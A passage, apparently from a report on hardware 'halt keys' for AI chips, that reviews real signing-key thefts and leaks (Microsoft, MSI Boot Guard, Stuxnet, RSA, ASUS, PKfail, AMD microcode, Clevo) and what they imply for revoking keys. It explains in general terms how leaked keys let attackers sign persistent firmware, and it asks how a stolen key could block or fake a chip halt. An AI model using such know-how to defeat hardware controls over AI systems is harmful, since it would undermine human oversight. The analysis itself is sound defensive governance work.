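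An authority that held a halt key would find it harder to cancel a stolen key than Microsoft did. In the published designs, each chip checks orders or licenses against a public key in its own fuses or firmware and does not download a list of trusted keys. The authority would have to change what each chip trusts, and the chips that matter most may be smuggled or offline, with owners unwilling to cooperate.

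### The theft that nobody has explained

When Microsoft realized that it had lost a signing key, it drew up 46 hypotheses about how it happened and assigned teams to each. One was that an insider stole the key when Microsoft created it, and another was that an adversary had a quantum computer powerful enough to work out the signing key from the public key. The teams had to try to prove how the theft occurred, show that the same method would no longer work, and show that Microsoft would now detect it. Nine months later the investigation was still open.

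On September 6, 2023, Microsoft published an apparent explanation. It said that its consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a file that records what was in a program's memory when it failed. Crash dumps should not contain signing keys, but Microsoft said that a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events, had left the key in this one. Staff then moved the file from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. Scanning tools did not detect the key. Storm-0558 later compromised the account of an engineer who had access to that environment.

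Microsoft said it had not kept logs long enough to confirm that the group copied the file, but called this "the most probable mechanism". The post also said the technical investigation had concluded.

The evidence is firmer that Storm-0558 had been inside Microsoft's corporate network. Microsoft told the Board that the group was there between April and August 2021. The group had apparently compromised an engineer's device at Affirmed Networks, a telecommunications software company, before Microsoft bought the company in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the group used a login token captured from the device to enter Microsoft's network as that employee. The intruders looked at documents about identity systems and the management of Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft believes this intrusion led to the theft of the key, mainly because it is the group's only other known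 intrusion, but it has no direct evidence of a connection.

Soon after publishing its post about the crash dump, Microsoft realized that it had never found a dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November 2023. Microsoft initially considered the errors "not material", but the Board disagreed and repeatedly asked when Microsoft would correct the post.

Microsoft added a correction on March 12, 2024, more than six months after the original post. It said it had not found a crash dump containing the key, and that the race condition had affected only whether such a file could leave the secure environment. Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that staff mistakes had let the key out of the signing environment and that the group had found it through the engineer's account. According to the Board, however, Microsoft had stopped considering the crash dump theory more probable than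 the others.

So nobody outside the group can say when it took the key. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update*, written before the correction, estimated that if Microsoft's September account was right, the group might have had the key for more than two years before anyone noticed. Without the crash dump as a starting point for that estimate, the theft could have happened at any time between the key's creation in 2016 and the attack in 2023.

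Microsoft has evidence that the group lost its access, since the group went back to phishing after the key was cancelled. But if Microsoft doesn't know how the key got out, it can't be certain that it has closed the route, which gives customers less reason to trust the replacement keys. For this reason, the Board considered the loss of a key by unknown means far more serious than an ordinary loss. It also said that whether the group had taken other keys remained unresolved.

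The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also pointed to a separate breach that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. In that breach, a group that the US government attributes to Russian intelligence read the email of senior Microsoft staff and later reached some of the company's source code.

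### What Microsoft has changed since

In November 2023 Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft planned to hold its signing keys in hardware security modules and in machines that keep data encrypted even while computing with it. It would rotate the keys automatically and frequently, with no possibility of human access.

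Microsoft's security chief, Charlie Bell, said in a statement quoted by TechTarget that by September 2024 both login systems were generating, storing and automatically rotating their signing keys in hardware security modules. Microsoft repeated this in its April 2025 progress post, *Securing our future*.

By then Microsoft was also moving the services that issue the tokens to confidential virtual machines, which keep their memory encrypted. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025), the consumer service already ran on them and the enterprise service was being moved. Microsoft later put the enterprise migration at about 95 percent, citing its November 2025 report. If the key did leak through a copy of a machine's memory, these changes should block that route. Bell was careful to say that they helped against the methods "we suspect the actor used".

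The latest updates contain less about signing keys. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) states in its summary that three of the program's objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress, without listing which. The accompanying post, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), gives no new figure for login tokens but sets a 2029 goal for moving critical products and services to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. That would address one of the more unusual of the 46 hypotheses.

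All these figures come from Microsoft. The Board had recommended that CISA check every year which of these practices the major cloud companies were following and publish the results, so that customers would not have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

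## Why could the Boot Guard keys leaked from MSI not be recalled?

Microsoft canceled its stolen key within weeks because it controlled the services that checked the key. MSI could not do the same when a criminal group published its signing keys in 2023, because the verifiers were inside computers it had already sold, and the fuses in each computer identified the key that computer would accept.

### How Boot Guard checks a computer's firmware

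A PC stores its firmware in a flash chip on the motherboard and runs it before the operating system loads. An attacker who can alter the firmware controls everything that starts after it. Intel Boot Guard checks the first part of the firmware before the processor runs it. Secure Boot in Windows PCs is a later check, which the firmware itself carries out when it hands over to the operating system.

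The manufacturer signs two short files for Boot Guard, the key manifest with its manifest key and the boot policy with its policy key. At the factory, it burns the hash of the manifest key's public half into fuses in the chipset, the processor's companion chip. According to *Bootguard*, by the security researcher Trammell Hudson, a new machine starts in a manufacturing mode, in which Intel's management controller copies the hash and some settings from flash memory into the fuses. The controller then sets one more fuse to record that manufacturing is over, and the copying routine never runs again.

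Each time the machine powers on, it goes through these steps:

1. The processor loads a small program signed by Intel into its own cache memory, verifies Intel's signature and runs the program.
2. The program reads the key manifest from flash. It hashes the manufacturer's public key stored there, compares the result with the hash in the fuses, and uses the key to verify the manifest's signature.
3. The manifest contains the hash of the policy key's public half. The program reads the boot policy, checks that the public key stored there matches this hash, and verifies the policy's signature.
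4. The boot policy contains the hash of the initial boot block, the first piece of the manufacturer's own firmware. The program hashes the block in flash and compares the two.
5. If everything matches, the processor runs the boot block, which then checks the rest of the firmware.

If a check fails, the fuse settings determine what happens next. Intel had not documented Boot Guard publicly, so outsiders had to reconstruct much of this by taking firmware apart, according to *Leaked Intel Boot Guard Keys* (2022) by Binarly, a company that searches firmware for security flaws.

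If an attacker adds a backdoor to the boot block, the block's hash no longer matches the boot policy. The attacker must then write a new policy and sign it with the policy key. Using a different key would require a new key manifest that lists it, and that manifest must be signed with the manifest key. The fuses prevent the attacker from substituting their own manifest key. Boot Guard therefore protects the machine as long as both keys stay secret.

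### Why a leaked manifest key keeps working

Because there are two keys, a manufacturer can recover if the policy key leaks. The manufacturer generates a new policy key, puts its hash in a new manifest, signs the manifest with the manifest key and sends out a firmware update. Each manifest has a version number, which is checked against a number in the fuses to stop an attacker from reinstalling the old manifest.

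If the manifest key leaks, the manufacturer has no higher key to fall back on. A thief can sign a manifest that has any version number and lists the thief's own policy key. The manufacturer can replace the manifest and the policy, but *Intel® Boot Guard*, a chapter of a guide to secure boot, explains that the hash in the hardware is read-only. The key does not expire either. The key manifest layout that Binarly published has a version number but no date.

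A machine that refused the leaked key would also refuse the manufacturer's genuine firmware, because its fuses contain the hash of only one manifest key. For as long as the manufacturer supports the machine, every update has to include a manifest signed with a key that criminals also have. The only way to get rid of the key is to replace the hardware. Binarly described such machines as "compromised forever" and advised people to treat them as if Boot Guard were switched off. Owners would notice nothing, because the machines still start and run normally.

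Other designs that store keys in fuses do allow revocation. Open Compute Project's *Secure Boot*, a set of requirements for data-center hardware, calls for a way to revoke or rotate the key that verifies firmware. One method is to give the chip several public keys at the factory and a table that marks which ones it should no longer accept. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* explains that the keys installed in advance then limit the number of replacements. Caliptra, an open design for the security block inside a chip, has four fuse bits for revoking the manufacturer's elliptic-curve keys, according to the industry group CHIPS Alliance.

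Spare keys help only if the thief did not take them too, and a company that stores all its keys in one place could lose them all at once. Still, the leaked MSI keys could not be recalled because of how Intel designed Boot Guard, and AI chips need not be designed that way. The product brief for Nvidia's H100 mentions key revocation, although some proposed off-switches for AI chips would hardwire a public key.

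### The break-in at MSI

Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* dates the attack to March 2023. A ransomware group called Money Message claimed to have taken 1.5 terabytes of data, including source code and databases, and demanded $4 million to return or delete it. In early April, MSI acknowledged an attack and told customers to download firmware only from its official website. MSI did not pay, and the group began publishing the files in early May.

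Money Message tried to sell the files back to MSI and, like Lapsus$, published them when that failed. Alex Matrosov, who runs Binarly, announced on May 4 that the files contained signing keys.

MSI seems to have made the keys easy to steal. Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* (2023) shows the folders in MSI's source code that held the keys, and concludes that MSI stored them there directly. It adds that most tools for generating Boot Guard signing keys are designed to read the signing key from an ordinary file. A hardware security module would have kept the keys out of the stolen files.

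The published files included the firmware-signing keys MSI used to sign the update packages that owners install, and the Boot Guard keys it used to sign the manifests and policies that the machine checks at startup. Reports agree that the firmware-signing keys affected 57 products, but differ on whether the Boot Guard keys affected 116 or 166.

Binarly has published two counts of the MSI devices affected by the leaked Boot Guard keys, 166 and 116. Its July 2023 post, *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys*, gives 166, as does iTnews' early report of the announcement, *MSI Boot Guard keys leaked*. Duo's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak* and Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* give 116. Matrosov and Pagani (2025) also counted 116 in Binarly's *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*. That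 is the company's most recent and most detailed count, so 116 is the better figure. The 166 may be a typing error.

Only four Boot Guard keys were used for all 116 products. By comparison, Binarly's 2022 survey of Lenovo's firmware found that the company had used 72 different manifest keys since 2015. Fewer keys are easier to guard, but losing one affects more machines.

Some reports added the two groups of products together. Wccftech's *MSI Breach Leaks Intel BootGuard & OEM Image Signing Keys* gave a total of over 200, although its own figures, 57 and 116, add up to 173. Even 173 is probably too high, because Binarly later found 57 products exposed to both kinds of key, which suggests that the smaller group lies entirely within the larger one. These are counts of models, and Binarly did not estimate how many machines of each model MSI had sold.

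Intel said that MSI would have generated the keys that headlines called "Intel Boot Guard keys", according to DecryptedTech's *Intel Investigating MSI Data Breach and Private Code Signing Key Theft*. Intel designed the check, but each manufacturer creates its own manifest and policy keys and has the hash burned into fuses in its own machines. This limits the damage from any single theft, because MSI's keys are useless on a computer whose fuses contain a different manufacturer's hash. It also makes Intel's customers responsible for keeping the keys safe.

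### Were other manufacturers affected?

In an early statement quoted in TechRadar's *Intel investigating BootGuard security key leak following MSI hack*, Matrosov said that "the whole Intel ecosystem is impacted" and that the leak could make Boot Guard ineffective on Intel's 11th, 12th and 13th generation processors. Binarly named Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro among the affected makers. According to an update in PC Gamer's *Intel Boot Guard private keys have reportedly leaked*, Supermicro replied that, based on its review at the time, its products were not affected.

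Intel also objected, saying in *Chips & Salsa Episode 59* that some stories had misunderstood what the keys did or mixed up separate incidents. It said that, to its knowledge, no Intel production signing key had leaked, and that it keeps those keys in hardware security modules. According to Intel, the Intel keys in the leaks were test keys it had given manufacturers to help them develop firmware, but it admitted that some of these had ended up in finished products.

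Binarly's 2025 count supports much of Intel's objection. It separates the leaked keys by origin:

| Leak | Keys | Products | Makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI, 2023 | 4 Boot Guard keys | 116 | MSI |
| MSI, 2023 | 27 firmware-signing keys | 57 | MSI |
| MSI, 2023 | 1 Intel key for manufacturers | 14 | HP, Lenovo, AOPEN, CompuLab, Star Labs |
| LC/FC, 2022 | 5 Boot Guard keys and 1 sensor-hub key | 47 | Lenovo, Supermicro, Intel |

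The four Boot Guard keys from MSI affected only MSI products. The damage to other makers came from the Intel key in the third row, which was in MSI's files but did not belong to MSI. Binarly also found it in Asus source code. On some older platforms, the key can sign parts of the firmware and create a token that unlocks debugging over USB, which lets someone control what the machine's components run. Binarly considered it more powerful than the Boot Guard keys but suspected it was left over from pre-production versions, which fits Intel's description of test keys. The fourteen affected products are only a small part of the Intel ecosystem.

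These numbers are minimums, because Binarly can count only products whose firmware it has examined. Binarly sells tools for finding such problems, so it had a commercial interest in raising the alarm. But its later figures are much more modest than its first announcement, which makes them easier to believe.

The other companies named in the early reports, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro, are the same ones affected by the separate leak in 2022. Supermicro could therefore have been right that the MSI breach did not affect it, even though some of its products used a key that had leaked months earlier.

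### The companion leak of 2022

In the fall of 2022, a user named LCFCASD posted 6 gigabytes of firmware material for Alder Lake, Intel's 12th-generation processors, on GitHub. The material came from LC/FC, which makes computers for Lenovo. It contained Intel's reference code, a version from the firmware supplier Insyde, and Lenovo's own additions. Nobody has established whether the user published it by mistake or as an attack. Intel confirmed that the source code was genuine, according to Eclypsium's *The Keys to the Kingdom and the Intel Boot Process*.

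Binarly examined the files that November and found both manifest and policy keys for four product lines. The manufacturer could not use the manifest keys to replace the policy keys, because both had leaked. But the danger seemed theoretical, because Binarly found no product that used the keys in the public firmware for Lenovo devices. Intel's startup program in the leaked files also carried a debug marking, which suggested that the keys belonged to test builds. Binarly wrote that "most likely we will never see such devices in the wild".

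By July 2023 Binarly had found the leaked keys on devices from Intel and Supermicro, and by 2025 it had counted 47 affected products. Binarly first guessed that Intel might be generating keys for its customers, but Intel wrote in a technical paper that some manufacturers had used the example keys in its reference code instead of making their own. Binarly then asked why Intel's server products also used the example keys.

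This history is a reason to be careful with early reassurance after a leak. In 2022 a manufacturer could truthfully have told customers that no known device used the keys. Products that did use them turned up later and were no less exposed for having been found late. Because the hash is permanent, nobody could fix the machines already sold.

### What an attacker still needs

An attacker with a Boot Guard key can sign altered firmware, but must also write it to the machine's flash chip. CERT/CC's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025), a warning about a later leak at another manufacturer, describes doing this through physical access to the computer or through an update mechanism that runs with high privileges.

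On the 57 MSI products affected by both kinds of leaked key, an attacker could install altered firmware from within the operating system. The attacker would sign the firmware's startup portion with MSI's Boot Guard keys and the update package with MSI's firmware-signing key. The usual update tools would install the package, and the machine would accept the altered firmware at the next start. Binarly concluded that this requires administrator rights on the computer but no further security flaw. The altered firmware would remain after the operating system was reinstalled or the hard drive replaced. On the other 59 products, the attacker would have to find another way past the update check or open the computer's case.

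MSI has a better chance of replacing its firmware-signing keys than its Boot Guard keys. According to Eclypsium, a PC checks updates against a certificate stored in its firmware, and a firmware update can in principle change that certificate. Owners would have to install the update, and someone with physical access could still bypass the check by writing to the flash chip directly.

The attack works in a laboratory. Binarly reports that other researchers used the leaked keys to sign a modified firmware image for an MSI device and installed it successfully. No public report appears to document anyone using the MSI or LC/FC keys against a real victim. Binarly also compared all the firmware images on MSI's website with earlier releases and concluded that nobody had implanted malicious code during the breach.

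The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring, because most security software does not examine firmware and would miss such an attack. But an intruder who already has administrator rights has little reason to tamper with the firmware, since they can steal files and passwords without doing so, and a botched change can leave the machine unable to start. The keys would be most useful to someone who wanted to stay hidden in a particular computer for years, and such an attacker would try hard to keep out of public reports.

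Matrosov and Pagani measured how long the exposure lasted by scanning firmware released between 2020 and 2025. The share of images that used leaked Boot Guard keys peaked around 2023, the year of the MSI leak, but some images released in 2025 still used them. They attributed this continued use to the hash in the fuses. A manufacturer can burn a new hash into the machines it builds from now on, but older machines keep the old hash until their owners throw them away.

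Owners can at least find out whether they are affected. The public halves of the keys are stored uncompressed in the firmware, so a program can search for them. Binarly published search rules for the leaked keys. After the MSI leak, a developer of firmware-update tools for Linux wrote on a GNOME blog that "there is basically no firmware security on most modern MSI hardware now". His software already warned owners whose machines used the leaked Lenovo keys, and he asked MSI owners to send in data from their machines so it could warn them too.

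## How else have hardware vendors lost control of their signatures?

In the Nvidia, Microsoft and MSI cases, an intruder obtained a copy of a signing key. Other vendors have lost control of their signatures in different ways. Intruders have signed malware through a vendor's own systems, PC makers have sold machines that trusted a test key, and AMD built a signature check that accepted forgeries. These differences matter for a halt key because a safeguard against one kind of failure, such as a hardware security module, may do nothing to prevent another.

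### Stolen secrets

Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, installed Windows drivers with valid signatures from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker. The Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda discovered the worm in June 2010, according to SPAMfighter's *Stuxnet Malware Signed With JMicron Certificate*. In mid-July the certificate authority VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate, which had already expired, according to Softpedia's *New Stuxnet-Related Malware Signed Using Certificate from JMicron*.

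On July 17 the security company ESET found another Stuxnet driver, this time signed in the name of JMicron, a second Taiwanese hardware maker. ESET knew that the attackers had stolen the certificate, rather than tricked an authority into issuing a new one, because JMicron had used the same certificate to sign its genuine drivers (Goretsky, 2010, *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568*). VeriSign revoked the certificate within five days. It would otherwise have been valid until July 2012, according to the security company F-Secure.

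Revocation had a limited effect. According to Kaspersky's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions*, the thieves could no longer sign new drivers, but Windows would still load the ones they had already signed, without any warning. Realtek's and JMicron's genuine drivers kept working for the same reason. A post on the cryptography mailing list said instead that owners could no longer install many genuine Realtek drivers without a warning, or use them at all on 64-bit Windows. Kaspersky's account better matches how Windows treated Nvidia's old signatures in 2022. In both accounts, Windows treated the worm's drivers and the genuine ones alike.

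Nobody has publicly explained how the thieves got the keys. Kaspersky noted that both companies had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, which could point to an insider, but thought a program that steals credentials was also possible. Five years later, according to CERT-EU (2019), the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, the attackers behind the Duqu malware used certificates from Foxconn, Realtek and JMicron. An attacker with keys from several vendors can keep signing malware after one vendor's certificate is revoked.

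In March 2011, the security company RSA lost a different type of secret. Millions of employees logged in to their companies' networks with its SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new code at regular intervals. The token calculates each code from a secret number called a seed, and the login server checks the code by repeating the calculation with its own copy of the seed. Unlike a signature scheme, this system has no public key, so anyone who copies the seeds from either side can generate valid codes.

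RSA itself detected the attack and disclosed it that month. Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* quotes RSA's assurance that the stolen information "does not enable a successful direct attack" on SecurID customers. On June 2, RSA confirmed that someone had used the information in an attempted attack on the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). RSA had still not said exactly what the intruders took. Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens* reports that many experts suspected they had taken the seeds.

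RSA could not cancel the old secrets remotely, so it offered customers new tokens. Its chairman, Art Coviello, told The Wall Street Journal that it would offer them to "virtually every customer we have", according to *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens* (2011). ITPro described a narrower offer, for customers focused on protecting intellectual property and corporate networks. RSA replaced tokens in the defense sector first, because it thought the attackers were after defense secrets.

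### Intruders who sign as the vendor

In January 2019, Kaspersky discovered that the official update servers of the Taiwanese computer maker ASUS were sending malware to its customers. The attackers had taken a genuine ASUS updater from 2015, replaced part of it with their own code and signed it again with an ASUS certificate (Kaspersky, 2019).

Kaspersky found the code on the computers of more than 57,000 of its users, but on most of them it did almost nothing. The code compared the computer's network hardware address with a built-in list and downloaded further malware only if it found a match. Kaspersky recovered just over 600 target addresses, so the attackers were after only a small fraction of the computers that accepted the signature.

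The campaign had probably been running for at least seven months. Someone had posted a screenshot of a suspicious ASUS update on Reddit in June 2018, and the malware that Kaspersky examined dated from that summer.

Kaspersky could not tell whether the attackers had copied the signing keys or had taken over a computer at ASUS that could sign with them. The attackers used two ordinary certificates, whereas recent genuine ASUS files carried an "extended validation" (EV) certificate, whose key the owner must keep in a hardware device. Kaspersky inferred that the attackers had no access to that device. If so, the device protected the EV key, but ASUS had left the two weaker certificates in use, and Windows accepted them just as readily.

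Revoking those certificates was awkward because ASUS had signed at least 3,000 genuine files with them. Kaspersky urged revocation anyway. A month after Kaspersky's first report, ASUS was still signing new software with one of the two.

Attackers can also target the certificate authority. On April 2, 2026, someone sent malware disguised as a screenshot to DigiCert, a large authority, through its customer chat. According to SecurityWeek, the malware infected two support computers, and the attackers used one of them to reach an internal support portal and obtain EV code-signing certificates. DigiCert found one infection the next day but the other only on April 14, a delay it blamed on faulty security software. It has since revoked the certificates. The ASUS intruders apparently could not get this type of certificate, and the DigiCert attackers got it without extracting a key from anyone's hardware.

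Verifiers can also mistake genuine certificates for malicious ones. Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, reports that a faulty update caused Microsoft's antivirus software to flag as malware some of DigiCert's root certificates, which sit at the top of its chain of trust. Microsoft released a corrected update.

### Leaked keys and test keys

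In November 2022 a Google report listed ten Android platform certificates whose keys had been used to sign malware. A phone maker uses its platform key to sign the core "android" application. Rapid7's *Leaked Android Platform Certificates Create Risks for Users* (2022) explains that any other app signed with that key can get the same system privileges without asking the user. The keys belonged to Samsung, LG, the chip maker MediaTek and smaller firms, including the maker of Walmart's Onn tablets, according to Schneier on Security's *Leaked Signing Keys Are Being Used to Sign Malware* (2022).

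Łukasz Siewierski of Google's Android security team had filed the report on November 11, but how long the keys had been circulating is unknown. Google advised the makers to replace the keys and said all the affected companies had taken steps to protect users. However, MalwareTips' *Samsung, LG, Mediatek certificates compromised to sign Android malware* found that Samsung was still signing apps with its leaked key. One likely reason is that Android normally accepts an app update only if the same key signed the earlier version, so a maker that changes its key risks breaking its updates.

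PC makers made an even simpler mistake, which Binarly named PKfail. Secure Boot relies on lists of permitted and forbidden keys, and the Platform Key controls changes to those lists. Anyone with the Platform Key's secret half can add their own key and start any software they like. Each PC maker should generate its own Platform Key, but many kept a test key that came with the firmware code they bought from American Megatrends International (AMI). AMI had shared the test keys with its business partners on the understanding that nobody would trust them.

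One certificate was named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* explains that the warning had no effect because the firmware checks only whether a key is in its local database, and no production step checked for such names.

*PKfail* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2024) traces how the secret half of one test key became public. On January 18, 2023, somebody uploaded it to GitHub among other firmware source code, protected only by a four-character password. The owner deleted the files in May, and AMI had the remaining copies taken down in June, but the Internet Archive had already saved them. Binarly noticed the key on real devices about a year later, told CERT/CC in April 2024 and published its findings in July. The general problem then turned out to have been on record since 2016.

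Binarly found test keys in over 10 percent of the firmware images it examined. The affected images covered almost 900 device models, and the oldest dated from May 2012. They contained 22 different test keys, only one of which is known to have leaked. Judging by its dates, the leaked key is the one that Matrosov and Pagani found in 364 products from seven makers, including Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. People who uploaded firmware to Binarly's free scanner also found test keys in cash machines and voting machines.

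Unlike a Boot Guard key, a Platform Key sits in rewritable memory, so makers can replace it with a firmware update. Microsoft and its partners also released a tool for replacing it. By October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani were finding almost no new firmware with the problem, though older machines stay exposed until their owners replace the key.

Supermicro's case shows how hard it can be to get rid of a test key. Matrosov and Pagani found one in the firmware of its management controllers, the small computers administrators use to operate servers remotely. Supermicro replied that the key had not leaked and that production keys might also protect the whole firmware image. Binarly accepted that the key had not leaked and considered the additional protection possible, but in 2025 Matrosov and Pagani reported that Supermicro was still signing parts of the firmware with the test key.

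In the most recent leak at a PC maker, Clevo, which builds laptops for other brands, included Boot Guard signing keys in a firmware update package. This leak involved neither a break-in nor a test key. Thierry Laurion, an outside researcher, alerted Binarly to the possible leak in March 2025, and Binarly listed eleven affected firmware versions, including nine for Gigabyte and XPG gaming laptops. As with MSI, Clevo cannot revoke the keys on machines it has already built, because the hash is in the fuses.

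### A check that accepted forgeries

AMD kept its signing key secret, but researchers at Google found a way to make its processors accept microcode that AMD had never signed. Microcode controls how a processor carries out its basic instructions, so someone who can replace it can change what an instruction does, for example by making the random-number instruction always return 4.

To verify a microcode update, an AMD processor first hashes the public key that comes with the update to confirm that the key is AMD's. It then hashes the update and checks the signature. A good hash function makes it impractical to find two inputs with the same hash, but AMD used CMAC, which is designed for two parties who share a secret key. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that anyone with the secret key can follow the calculation and adjust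 a different input until the result is the same.

Every processor had to contain this secret key to do the check, so extracting it from one chip would have been enough to attack all of them. Google's team found that it was an example key published by the US standards agency NIST. AMD had used it from its first Zen processors, launched in 2017, to at least the fourth generation. The team used the key to create new public keys with the same hash as AMD's, so the processors accepted them. The team also created updates that matched a signature AMD had made for something else.

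Google reported the flaw to AMD on September 25, 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix on December 17. The two companies planned to keep it secret until February 3, 2025, but ASUS mentioned it in the notes for a motherboard update in January and then deleted the reference. In April AMD added its fifth generation to the list of affected chips.

An attacker needs administrator rights to load microcode. The danger is greatest on rented servers, where AMD says the flaw in its microcode signature verification could break the protection that shields a customer's virtual machine from the server's operator. AMD had received no reports of real attacks, according to MiTAC Computing's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025).

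The fix replaces the weak function with a secure one, and a separate security processor applies it before the main processor can load a forged update. The fix protects only machines whose owners install it. Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* describes using unpatched AMD machines to run and study custom microcode.

An AI chip with a flaw like this in its license check could accept licenses that nobody had signed with the halt key. If the check were built into the silicon, as in Petrie's later design, the maker could not repair it with an update. AMD could repair its flaw because it had a trusted way to change the check. But the same method could be used to remove the check, so a repairable design makes the firmware key more valuable to a thief.

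A vendor can also sign something dangerous by mistake. In 2025 Matrosov and Pagani described a startup program with a security flaw, signed under a Microsoft certificate that nearly every PC trusts. An attacker could copy the program to another PC and use the flaw to bypass Secure Boot. The remedy is to add such programs to the list of forbidden software, but the list has had gaps. When Microsoft blocked a group of vulnerable startup programs in July 2024, the industry body that maintains the shared list did not add them, so devices that relied on that list still accepted the programs for about six months.

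### The cases compared

The table lists the main cases by the year they became public. "Reach" means what a valid signature or code could affect.

| Case | What went wrong | Reach | Time to discovery | Who found it | Could the vendor withdraw the key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realtek and JMicron, 2010 | Theft, method unknown | Windows drivers | Unknown | VirusBlokAda and ESET | Yes, but drivers the thieves had already signed still loaded |
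| RSA, 2011 | Theft, probably of token seeds | Corporate logins by millions of people | Unknown; RSA disclosed it the same month | RSA | Only by replacing the tokens |
| ASUS, 2019 | Copied keys or a hijacked signing system | Software updates for ASUS computers | At least seven months | Kaspersky | Yes, at a cost to 3,000 genuine files |
| Nvidia, 2022 | Theft of two keys with expired certificates | Windows drivers | Under two weeks | Researchers, after the thieves published the keys | Yes, at a cost to genuine drivers |
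| Android makers, 2022 | Leak, cause unknown | System privileges on the makers' devices | Unknown | Google | Yes, but Samsung was slow to switch |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Theft, method unknown | Consumer and enterprise mail, possibly other services | A month from first known use; theft possibly years earlier | US State Department | Yes, in under three weeks |
| MSI, 2023 | Theft | Startup firmware of 116 products | About two months | Binarly, after the thieves published the keys | No |
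| PKfail, 2024 | Test keys in finished products, one of them leaked | Secure Boot on almost 900 models | 15 months after the leak | Binarly | Yes, if owners update |
| AMD, 2025 | Weak check, no theft | Microcode on five processor generations | About seven years | Google | Not applicable; AMD replaced the check, if owners update |
| Clevo, 2025 | Keys left in an update package | Startup firmware of at least 11 versions | Unknown | Thierry Laurion | No |

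Of the companies in the table, only RSA is publicly known to have detected the loss of its secrets before anyone else did. Nvidia and MSI may have noticed their break-ins, but outsiders identified the keys in the published files.

Whether a vendor could withdraw a key depended mostly on who controlled the verifier and whether the public key in it could be changed. The disruption from withdrawing a key also mattered, since ASUS and Nvidia had signed a lot of legitimate software with theirs.

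### What the record can support

These cases show that large, technically skilled companies lose signing keys and may not find out for months or years, but not how often this happens.

RSA noticed its own break-in, but every other case in the table came to light because someone used the key, published it or went looking for a flaw. A thief who copies a key and keeps it for later may never appear in such a table. The closest example is the Microsoft intrusion, because nobody knows how long the intruders had the key before they used it. The table therefore overrepresents thieves who reveal themselves, such as Lapsus$. This matters for a halt key because a government that stole one for use in a crisis would have little reason to use it beforehand.

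Counting is also difficult because the cases differ in scale and kind. One theft at MSI exposed 32 keys, while PKfail involved 22 keys, of which one is known to have leaked. One key gave access to the American commerce secretary's email, while another belonged to an expired certificate for graphics drivers.

Even with a perfect count of thefts, we could not calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many comparable keys exist. Suppose ten vendors had lost a key over fifteen years. If 100 vendors held such keys, each vendor's chance of losing one in a given year would be 10 divided by 1,500, or about 0.7 percent, and if 10,000 vendors held them, it would be about 0.007 percent. If only one theft in five became public, both figures would be five times too low. The table is consistent with all of these possibilities.

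Larger surveys of signed malware have the same weakness, because they can count only malware that somebody has already collected. Schneier on Security's *Signed Malware* describes a study that found 189 malware samples with valid signatures made with compromised certificates, the earliest from 2003. Of those certificates, 109 were still valid. The study shows that such abuse is more common than people had thought.

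People who handle abuse reports believe that theft is fairly rare. An expert quoted anonymously in *2025-10-17 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2025), published by the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and software makers, said that criminals running large campaigns need a steady supply of new certificates, so they usually set up shell companies and apply for their own. According to CERT-EU, a certificate obtained under a name the attacker chose is also safer to use, because authorities usually revoke a stolen certificate once they know about the theft.

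The forum's expert associated stolen certificates with well-resourced attackers who can break into companies. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it is more worrying than reassuring for halt keys. Ordinary criminals can cheaply get a software certificate without stealing it, by setting up a shell company and applying for one. Nobody can get a halt key that way, so an attacker would have to steal it or corrupt someone with access to it.

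### Has anyone stolen a chip maker's root key?

The most relevant theft would be of a chip maker's root key, which is at the top of the chain of keys that its chips trust when they start. For an AI chip, this would be the firmware key or a key above it. None of the cases here involves such a theft, nor do the other incidents in Matrosov and Pagani's review of firmware failures between 2022 and 2025.

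Several chip makers have lost less important keys. Realtek, JMicron and Nvidia lost keys for signing Windows drivers, and MediaTek lost one for Android. The lost key closest to a root key is the Intel key found in MSI's files, which Intel says was only a test key.

Root keys are plausibly safer, because a maker needs them less often than the keys it uses for everyday software and can keep them in hardware security modules, as Intel says it does. But the absence of a known case is weak evidence, because people found most of these leaks by examining malware, published files and PC firmware, where a stolen but unused root key would not show up. The maker might not know about the theft either. Microsoft learned that someone was misusing one of its most powerful keys only after a customer reported strange activity in its mail.

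## What could a thief do with a stolen halt key?

A thief with a halt key could cause a false halt, stopping chips without an order from the legitimate authority. The thief could also cause a blocked halt, in which chips keep running after the authority orders them to stop.

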